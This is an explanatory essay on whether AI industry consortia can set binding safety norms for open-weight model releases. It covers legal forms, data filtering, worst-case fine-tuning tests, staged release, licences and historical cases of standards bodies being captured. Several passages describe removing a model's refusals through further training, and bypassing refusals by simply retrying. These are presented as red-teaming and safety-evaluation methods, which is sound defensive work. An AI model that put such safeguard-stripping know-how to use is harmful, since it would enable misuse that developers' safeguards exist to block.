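# Can industry consortia set credible safety norms for openly released AI models?

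## What are AI consortia, and when does a norm bind?

An AI consortium is an organisation that member companies fund and largely govern. Members that compete with each other may still want to agree on a technical standard, pool research funding or present a common position to legislators. Since 2016, AI companies have set up a number of consortia, and several deal with the safety of models that developers publish for anyone to download.

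People disagree about what AI consortia are for. Supporters think they are the quickest way to get competitors to adopt the same precautions, because the engineers who understand the models work for the members. Sceptics think companies use a consortium's name or documents to gain trust or fend off regulation, without changing what they do. A consortium's charter rarely settles the matter. It helps more to examine a particular safety norm, which is a stated expectation about what a developer does before, at or after a model's release. The useful questions are what the norm requires of members and what happens to a member that ignores it.

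### What developers publish, and why they cannot take it back

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, and the finished weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A company with a closed model keeps these files on its own servers and answers users' requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code used to train it.

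"Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI. The AI definition requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must still describe it. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission.

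Many well-known models do not meet this definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested existing models against it passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. They failed Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok because the models lacked required components, had overly restrictive legal terms, or both. These models are now old, and the Initiative never meant the results as certification. Still, all the models that failed came from companies with products to sell, while research groups made every model that passed except T5.

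The Initiative deliberately left safety requirements out of its definition and treats responsible development as a separate discussion. A developer can test a model as thoroughly as it likes before release and still call it open source. The label apparently rules out a licence that forbids dangerous uses, because that would conflict with the freedom to use the system for any purpose. A developer that wants such terms can still publish the weights, but cannot call the model open source.

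An open release is also permanent. When a company finds a flaw in a closed model, it can patch the copy on its servers, suspend an account or switch the model off. After an open release, the developer can delete its download page, and a host (a platform such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes weights) can take the files down, but neither can reach the copies other people have already downloaded. Those copies run without any connection to the developer, and their owners can alter them and upload them elsewhere. If the release meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, they have the developer's permission to do so. Nearly all the leverage over an open-weight model therefore exists before the upload, although a later penalty might deter the next developer.

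### Three legal forms

Most of the bodies that matter here are American non-profits, and US tax law shapes what they may do.

A 501(c)(3) organisation, named after its paragraph in the US tax code, is a charity. The IRS, the federal tax authority, requires it to operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as education or science, and not for the benefit of private interests. It may lobby a little, but not as a substantial part of its work, and it must stay out of election campaigns. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The IRS warns applicants that a charity risks losing its exemption if it provides a substantial private benefit, financial or otherwise, to a person or company.

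Partnership on AI has this form. It began with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding counts as a gift with no earmark, a rule meant to keep funders from steering the agenda. Partnership on AI also seeks donations from philanthropies and individuals in *Support PAI Today*, so it is a consortium only in a loose sense.

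A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, a category that includes trade associations. The IRS expects it to improve conditions for a whole line of business, not to perform particular services for individual persons or promote a single brand. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, it must also receive meaningful support from its members. It may lobby on anything germane to its purpose, even as its sole activity, but it may then have to tell members what share of their dues went on lobbying or pay a tax on that amount. Dues are not charitable gifts, but companies can deduct them as a business expense where they are ordinary and necessary. So a company may well get a deduction whichever type of organisation it pays, except on the part spent on lobbying.

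The trade-association form allows costly safety rules, but a rule has to be good for the industry, and the public's safety counts to the extent that the industry gains from it. The industry may gain quite a lot if one member's accident would damage all of them. Because of the ban on services to individual persons, an association that spent most of its effort testing its members' models one by one might have to show that the whole trade benefited.

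A consortium's legal form is a poor guide to how it spends its money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a 501(c)(6) that does no lobbying. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, runs both a charity and a trade association, and company dues to the association fund policy work and advocacy.

A project fund is a budget and a board inside a larger foundation, not a separate tax category. The foundation supplies the legal entity, bookkeeping and staff, and the fund serves its paying members and the projects they choose, within limits the foundation sets. The usual parent is the Linux Foundation, a 501(c)(6) that supports Linux and much other open-source software. Its *FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* governs a small fund for AI software in the financial industry. Each company that pays $100,000 a year appoints one voting member of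 the fund's board. Approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies join free but appoint no board members. The board draws up the budget and can set up programmes to certify that products conform to the fund's projects. The Linux Foundation holds the money, has the final say over its use, and takes 9% of the first million dollars of yearly receipts and 6% of anything above that for administration. It must also approve any change to the fund's charter.

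The Linux Foundation also hosts larger AI bodies. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation to host software and conventions for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its top membership tier costs $350,000, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the following June, will write criteria for assessing AI systems.

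### When a norm binds

A norm binds when it is specific, members must give something up to follow it, someone checks whether they comply, and breaches have consequences.

A norm's content is definite if two people with the same facts would agree on whether a member had complied. The norm must also require something the member would not have done anyway, such as spending money or delaying or dropping a release. A precise rule can fail this test by only describing what every member already does. Checking is more valuable the less the checker depends on the member. Consequences for breaking the norm can range from a published finding to expulsion, a fine, or intervention by a regulator.

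Two hypothetical rules are "we support responsible release" and "no release until an outside tester has reported on a fine-tuned version". Fine-tuning is further training, often on a fairly small set of examples, that can change how a model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune the model, which is why the second rule requires testing a fine-tuned version.

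A rule requiring responsible release has no definite content if opposite actions both comply with it. A member that uploads a new model without any safety testing can argue that openness is responsible, because thousands of outsiders can now inspect the model. A rival that cancels its own release can cite the same rule. If both comply, the rule also fails the other tests: members give up nothing, a checker would have nothing to look for, and nobody can identify a breach to punish.

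The Friday upload clearly breaches the outside-tester rule unless a report already exists. To comply, a developer must pay a fee, commit some engineers' time and, above all, delay the release, during which competitors may publish first. The rule adds no burden for a member that always commissions such tests. Checking compliance could be as simple as comparing the dates of the report and the upload, provided the tester publishes the report. Otherwise, everyone else has to take the developer's word.

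The rule still has gaps. It doesn't require the report to be favourable, so a member could receive alarming findings, upload the model the next day and still comply. The "outside tester" could be a contractor who depends on the member for income. An hour of mild extra training would be enough to produce "a fine-tuned version". The rule also sets no penalty for breaking it. A good drafter could easily close most of these gaps, but wording alone can't provide a penalty or a checker, which a consortium has to agree to and pay for. As it stands, the rule passes on content, probably passes on cost, and fails on consequences. Whether it passes on checking depends on who gets to see the report.

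Consortia already write binding norms about money. In the financial-industry fund, a company that signs the Linux Foundation agreement at the $100,000 level commits for two years. It must pay within thirty days of the invoice and gets no refund, even if it resigns. Under the agreement, signing creates "an irrevocable, binding obligation". The obligation is exact and costly, and the foundation knows who has paid because it sends the invoices. Under bylaws adopted in March 2024, the foundation can expel members that have not paid (Linux Foundation, 2024).

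Many of these rules would work just as well for safety. Members of the fund also agree to comply with whatever policies its board later adopts. A majority of the foundation's own directors can expel a company for any reason, after fifteen days' notice and a chance to be heard, and their decision is final. A body of this kind therefore already has the legal power to bind its members to a safety norm, but someone would have to propose the norm, and a board on which the largest payers hold seats would have to vote for it.

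### How norms go wrong

Researchers who study self-regulation have names for the usual troubles.

Capture is control of a rule-making body by those its rules should restrain. Consortia are partly designed this way, since members write their own rules. The practical issue is whether anyone else has enough say to object.

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. A developer that skips outside testing still benefits from whatever public trust careful developers have earned for open-weight models in general.

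Adverse selection is the tendency of a programme with weak enforcement to attract the worst performers, because they gain more from its reputation than companies with excellent safety records do.

Companies engage in forum shopping when they choose the standards body most likely to approve what they already do. AI companies have several to choose from. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine bodies and standards processes in which the company takes part, including the Coalition for Secure AI and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A company with that many options can often respond to a strict draft it dislikes in one place by putting its effort into another. But a long list is not evidence of forum shopping, since many of these groups work on different subjects.

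### The main bodies

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 technology companies led by Nvidia, started in July 2026 and opposes calls to restrict access to open models (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*). The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan in September 2026. It was expected to launch at the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It is reportedly modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

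The AI Alliance focuses mainly on open models, which are also a large part of the Open Secure AI Alliance's case. The other bodies deal with AI more broadly, so their work involves open-weight models mainly when a member releases one.

| Body | Founded | Who pays or backs it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Philanthropies, companies and individual donors | Help AI bring good outcomes for people and society, through tools, recommendations and meetings |
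| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Fees from member firms | Identify best practices, advance research and share information on the safety and security of the most advanced models |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | Company dues in the trade association; contributed resources in the charity | Advance open-source AI while promoting transparency, safety and responsible development |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | Member fees, by tier | Advance the adoption of leading open-source AI projects |
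| Appia Foundation | 2026 | Members of this Linux Foundation project, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens | Turn international standards into criteria for assessing AI systems |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | More than 40 technology companies, with Nvidia in the lead | Develop open-source tools and techniques for cyber defence with AI |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Set safety standards for frontier AI |

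## What can a safety norm require before weights are released?

A company with a closed model can catch a good deal of misuse after launch by looking for suspicious requests, blocking dangerous answers with filters, and banning the accounts responsible. When people run downloaded weights themselves, the developer can't see their requests or ban them. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off.

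Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, carries over to the released weights but offers little protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks until the testers tried again. Further training can remove refusals altogether. A norm can therefore mainly govern how the developer prepares the model and whether, and how fast, it releases the weights.

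### Filtering the training data

At the earliest stage, a norm can require developers to remove hazardous documents from the training data. The model then never learns what those documents contain, so users cannot unlock that knowledge later.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two suspect terms, which let about 92% of documents through without further review. In some versions a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents, while in the strictest the researchers discarded them all. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower on this material but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the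 researchers tried to teach the material back, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), over ten times more than models given safeguards after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps when separate teams attack them.

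Ten thousand steps may not slow an attacker much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), points out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody knows whether gathering the right text would delay an attacker for long. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The models were also weak by commercial standards. The researchers stopped training once the models could answer about half the questions on a four-option biology test.

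Milder filtering worked less well for OpenAI. Before training gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, the company roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. Halving the data on a topic is a much weaker measure than deleting it, so the two results don't really conflict. But either measure would satisfy a rule that read only "members shall filter hazardous data".

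Filtering training data takes little computation. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used under 1% of the computation that training did. A mistake can waste more, because a developer may notice a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. A consortium also can't impose filtering on a model that has already been trained. The method is better suited to dangers from pathogens than to cyberattacks, because much knowledge about pathogens sits in particular documents, while attacking computers takes many of the same skills as defending them.

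A filtering requirement is hard to check because most developers keep their training data private, and Casper and colleagues judge cryptographic proofs of what went into a large model to be far too expensive for now. An independent tester can at least find out whether the filter worked by questioning the released model and trying to teach it the missing material. Outsiders can search the training data for the documents only if the developer publishes it.

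### Testing the model an attacker would build

Ordinary safety tests examine a model as the developer ships it. For a model with open weights, it is more useful to test what other people could turn it into.

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, ran such a test before the release of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. When they retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero and it kept its general ability. They also tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, by giving it expert material and practice with a web browser, and in hacking, by using 264 exercises from security competitions.

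On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a competing open model. Practice at hacking barely improved the altered model's performance, which stayed below o3's, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

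OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its label for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group also rated the altered gpt-oss below "High". The researchers acknowledge that they may have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve, because their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided to release gpt-oss.

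Newer evidence has weakened the reassuring result for hacking. By July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A month later, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws.

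OpenAI's method has held up better, but few developers copied it at first. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025 and found a test of this kind reported only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of their proposed standards for evaluating open weights, and most met none.

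At least two later releases did include such tests. Thinking Machines removed the refusals from versions of its Inkling models and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar exercise for a fully open multilingual model, whose developers gave outside testers the versions without safeguards and carried out a manual review that could block the release.

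Independent testers can check this practice better than any other, because anyone with the skill and hardware can repeat the work once the weights are out. Governments already test open models. AISI and its American counterpart jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking. A norm would need to require the outside report before release, because a later test can't stop the weights from getting out. Removing refusals and rerunning existing tests costs little for a large developer, but training a model for maximum danger on OpenAI's scale is expensive, and many smaller developers couldn't afford it.

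### How much danger does one more model add?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond that from existing models or other technologies. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk.

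The reasoning seems sound for a single release. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents hardly any harm. It also deprives researchers and defenders of a model they could use. Staff at Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate a break-in.

Small permitted increases in risk can add up over repeated releases. Suppose a consortium allows any release that scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Five successive releases could each score three points higher than the last and still comply. The best open model would then score fifteen points higher than at the start, although no member ever decided that this was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

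A marginal rule also depends on who sets the baseline. The most dangerous open model may come from an outside developer that did no safety testing, and its release would loosen the rule for every consortium member.

Test scores also leave out price. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A model with no new abilities can still make existing ones affordable to many more people. Thinking Machines considered accessibility for this reason, while Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they didn't measure.

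An absolute limit would stop the drift, because no member could release a model above a set level of danger, whatever others had done. It could also make members withhold models whose equivalents are already widely used, though. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety group Concordia AI. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. They would set the limits lower for open weights than for closed models, and have developers periodically review the cumulative trend. But the limits depend on an overall judgement that includes how much harm a society can absorb, so two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

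### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first giving selected partners access through its own servers, then opening that service to the public, then letting customers fine-tune the model there, and finally publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, the developer can still monitor use and withdraw access. Meanwhile, security specialists have time to find and repair the flaws that attackers with the same model would look for.

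In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions during the delay, and Z.ai released the weights after that evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Tse and colleagues later held up the release as an example to follow, but they include Z.ai staff, so they are hardly neutral.

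Two weeks is also a short time. Z.ai's ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and volunteers maintain many such projects.

The main drawback is delay, which anyone can measure from the announcement and upload dates. It is much harder to tell whether the partners could have stopped the release, or what they would have had to find to do so. Thinking Machines also staged a release. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was previewing Inkling-Small and would publish its weights after testing. But the company says it hasn't decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that government AI safety institutes should develop these thresholds. For now, a consortium could more easily set a minimum wait than a standard for deciding when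 the wait should end.

### Documentation and licences

Documentation is probably the easiest thing to require. Developers usually publish a model card, a page that describes what a model does and where it fails. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had some safety-specific content, though much of it was thin. Developers often warned that a model might produce harmful output without explaining how anyone had tested it, and the more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

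Careful testing doesn't guarantee a good model card either. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found Inkling's card much shorter than he expected from American labs, and its training-data document almost empty. Chae and colleagues want cards to name the other models that shaped a new one. Inkling's card would then name Kimi K2.5, which generated some of the data for Inkling's final training phase. Anyone can see whether a card has the required entries, but checking whether they are true takes the same tests as before.

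Licences set the legal terms for using the weights, and some restrict what the weights may be used for. The OpenRAIL-M licence from BigCode (2023), a research project on models that write code, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to pass on similar restrictions. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), licences in this family prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation.

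Permissive licences let people use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose, usually on condition that they keep the legal notices. MIT and Apache 2.0 were first written for ordinary software. The Linux Foundation maintains OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence for AI models. Nvidia used version 1.1 for its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). In Chae and colleagues' sample, 61% of models had permissive licences and only 21% had an acceptable-use policy.

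Whichever type of licence a developer picks, the right to sue normally belongs to that developer. A foundation that drafts the text gains no claim over somebody else's model. OpenMDW forbids no uses, so the developer has no misuse to sue over. With a restrictive licence, the developer has to discover misuse on a machine it can't monitor, identify the person responsible and persuade a court that the terms apply. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would agree. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not cover weights, and American courts are sceptical of terms that users never clearly accepted. A use policy posted separately from a permissive licence, as Alibaba does for its Qwen models, is weaker still, because the licence has already granted the rights that the policy is meant to limit.

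Restrictive license terms might deter a company with lawyers, but they won't deter a criminal. They also give a host grounds for removing a copy. A developer that uses them loses the open-source label.

### Preparing for a failure after release

Before uploading the weights, a developer can publish an address for reports of serious flaws and agree with its hosts on how they will respond, such as by adding a warning, restricting downloads or deleting the files. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the reporting step, telling security researchers how to report a flaw and what response to expect. Running a reporting channel takes some staff time, and a consortium could check it by sending a test report and timing the reply.

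Such plans can only limit the damage. GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads by 2 September 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, less than three weeks after Z.ai announced the model. Deleting the hosted model would not have removed any of those copies, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Hosts also struggle to find altered copies under new names. Casper and colleagues estimate that, with current methods, tracing which model descends from which across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Tse and colleagues therefore want hosts and companies that adapt models to take on duties of their own, as does Partnership on AI in its release guidance.

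### What a consortium could write down now

The strongest candidate for a rule is a requirement to test the model with its refusals removed. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus developers have all done this, so no member could call it impractical. Their work also helps define "a fine-tuned version", a term the outside-tester rule left undefined. The consortium could define it as a version that refuses almost nothing on a named set of harmful prompts. It could require developers to train a model to be as dangerous as possible, which is expensive, only when the model is close to the most capable in hacking or biology.

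Required model-card entries are also ready to adopt, and they could cover filtering. Each member could decide whether to filter, but would have to state what it removed and how much, so testers would have a specific claim to check. A reporting contact and a minimum wait before releasing highly capable models would be just as easy to specify.

Requiring developers to make safeguards hard to remove would be premature, because none has shown that it can do so at scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no such safeguards for the open releases of Google, Meta or xAI. A norm could also require use restrictions, for which lawyers drafted suitable terms years ago, but developers have little means of enforcing them.

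Here, as in the outside-tester rule, there is no common limit at which a member must stop a release. Members may take years to agree on one. In the meantime, a consortium could require each member to publish its own limit before testing begins, so that everyone can see if the member later changes it.

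## Do the members who pay most control the rules?

A consortium adopts these rules by vote, and the voters usually include companies that sell the product in question. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and a few of their votes went wrong in well-documented ways.

### Three disputed votes

The clearest case concerns electrical conduit, the hollow tubing that carries wires through walls. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, when almost all conduit was steel, a manufacturer called Carlon wanted the Code to allow plastic conduit. Plastic bent more easily and cost less to install, but there was some scientific reason to fear that it would give off toxic fumes in a fire.

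To prevent domination, NFPA already barred any single interest from holding more than a third of the seats on the expert panels that reviewed proposals, as Judge Lumbard (1987) explained in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The conduit panel first rejected plastic, then approved it in December 1979 after further tests. But the members who came to the annual meeting the following May would make the final decision by simple majority, and anyone who had been a member for thirty days could vote. Early in 1980, Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met other steel companies, and they agreed to bring as many voters as they could.

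The steel companies brought 230 recruits to vote. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products. The companies spent over $100,000 on fees and travel, a few hundred dollars per vote. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The motion to send plastic conduit back to the panel passed 394 to 390, and would have lost 390 to 164 without the recruits. NFPA's board rejected Carlon's appeal, ruling that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

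Carlon's parent company sued under competition law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that its conduct was no worse than lobbying a legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that rounding up supporters is a normal way to win an election, but that private standards deserve trust only if some safeguard stops members with a financial interest from biasing them. NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in the 1984 Code, and for all buildings in 1987.

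The jury also found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. Allied kept a safety code strict by packing the meeting. A company can gain as much from a strict rule that falls mainly on its rivals as from a weak rule, though critics of industry bodies usually expect capture to produce weak ones. Companies that sell access to closed models could support a harsh rule on open weights for the same reason.

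NFPA has since tightened its rules. Voters must now have joined at least 180 days before the meeting, according to Hoey (2021), in *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*. That would probably have stopped Allied, because 180 days before a May meeting falls in November, before the panel had approved plastic. A floor vote may also no longer be final. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*, a successful motion goes back to the technical committee, which must accept it by a two-thirds vote. NFPA also asks participants to follow its rules "both in letter and in spirit", which Allied's recruits did not do.

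The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, had a different weakness. A company could gain votes in its wireless working groups by sending more employees and consultants, because each person who attended enough meetings got a vote. Intel and Motorola complained that the 802.20 group, which was writing a mobile broadband standard, had left them too little time to prepare competing proposals, and critics accused its chair of favouring Qualcomm. In June 2006 IEEE's standards board suspended the group until October, citing a lack of transparency, possible "dominance" and other irregularities. The board then reorganised the group under new leadership. In July 2007 IEEE gave each organisation in the group a single vote, however many people it sent.

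The third dispute was over Microsoft's effort to have the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind Word and Excel. ISO's voters are national standards bodies, one per country. To pass, the format needed approval from two-thirds of the countries that had signed up as active members, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be negative. Abstentions were not counted. The format failed both tests in September 2007, when 17 of 32 active members approved it (53%) and 18 of all 69 votes were negative (26%). Countries could change their votes after a meeting to revise the text, and by the end of March 2008 the format had passed, with 24 of 32 active members approving and only 10 of all 71 votes negative.

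Much of the fight took place inside the national bodies, where joining was often cheap. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the relevant committee shortly before it voted in favour. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote, and said this broke its policy. The Swedish institute cancelled the result, but its formal reason was that one participant had voted twice. Microsoft's opponents, including IBM, also campaigned. ISO let the international result stand and rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela in August 2008. Of the three bodies, ISO changed the least in response.

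### Conflict without paid seats

These campaigns worked because membership was cheap and the side with more members could win votes. None depended on buying a board seat. A body might therefore do better to drop formal votes and decide by consensus. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) tested how well consensus works at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can join its discussions without buying a seat, and its working groups look for rough agreement.

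Between 1993 and 2003 the Task Force became slower at producing standards. Simcoe used the e-mail addresses on mailing lists to estimate how commercial each working group was. He then compared proposals that could become standards with informational papers that nobody had to follow. In more commercial groups, proposed standards took longer relative to informational papers. If harder technology were the cause, both should have slowed down. Simcoe concluded that companies were fighting over who would gain from each standard.

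A release norm for open weights would probably cause the same kind of dispute, even if membership fees were abolished. A minimum wait before publication would be a heavy burden for a company that competes by publishing weights first and no burden for one that never publishes them.

Open-source projects offer some evidence that authority doesn't have to go to whoever pays. Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007) studies Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its members built up formal authority over several years, adopting a constitution and electing a leader whose powers they deliberately limited. They came to prefer leaders who had helped build the organisation over those with only technical achievements, and no company could buy the post. But Debian is one community, and its volunteers were writing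 rules for their own work, which didn't require rival companies to pay for staff or delay a product.

The Linux Foundation moved the other way in January 2016, when it removed from its bylaws the right of individual supporters to elect two of its directors. Companies kept their right to choose directors by membership class. Karen Sandler, who ran a non-profit that was funding a lawsuit to enforce the Linux licence, had recently announced that she would stand for election. Critics suspected a connection, though nobody has shown one. The foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, said the change brought the way it recruited community directors into line with similar organisations.

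### What a seat costs now

The Linux Foundation's AI bodies publish their membership fees. At the Agentic AI Foundation, Platinum membership costs $350,000 a year for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation and $370,000 for others. Each Platinum member gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board and direct input on strategy, new projects and policy. There are only eight Platinum places, all marked "Not Available", so a newcomer can't buy one.

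Gold members pay $200,000 or $220,000 and can nominate someone for a shared board seat, which they fill by election. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on headcount and whether they already belong to the Linux Foundation. They can join working groups and nominate people to committees, but the published benefits include no board seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as non-voting Associates.

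The Agentic AI Foundation's Gold members pay more as a group than its Platinum members, but they have one board seat and the Platinum members have eight. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold members in February. At list prices, those 18 owe at least $3.6 million a year in total, while the eight Platinum members owe about $2.8 million. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, mentions one Gold representative on the board, an engineering executive at Shopify.

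The same announcement listed 79 new Silver members, including Mistral AI, a French company that publishes open-weight models, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Both would have strong views on a release norm, but Silver membership doesn't give either of them a board vote.

Some important details appear only in charters. Two other funds at the Linux Foundation show how it usually arranges them, though their tiers are called "Premier" and "General" instead of Platinum and the lower tiers. The first fund supports OpenSearch, a free search program. Under the Linux Foundation's *The OpenSearch Software Foundation Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, each Premier member pays $150,000 a year and appoints one board member. General members get one representative for every five companies, up to three. The governing board, not the General members, selects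 these representatives from a list of nominees, so the largest payers can have a say in who represents the smaller ones. The board's chair must be a Premier representative, and meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise.

The second fund supports confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. Its General members do elect their own representatives, one for every ten companies and at most four, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The governing board decides how the election works.

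Both charters treat a company and its subsidiaries as a single member with one appointed representative. The steel companies' tactic would not work under this rule, because Allied would gain nothing by sending 155 people. The members who pay most get their advantage from the number of seats their tier holds.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a foundation's board has twelve seats: eight Platinum, three Gold and one Silver. The board votes on the rule from earlier, that no member may publish weights until an outside tester has reported on a fine-tuned version. A simple majority is seven votes and two-thirds is eight, so the Platinum members can pass the rule on their own under either threshold. The Gold and Silver members have four votes, too few to pass or block it.

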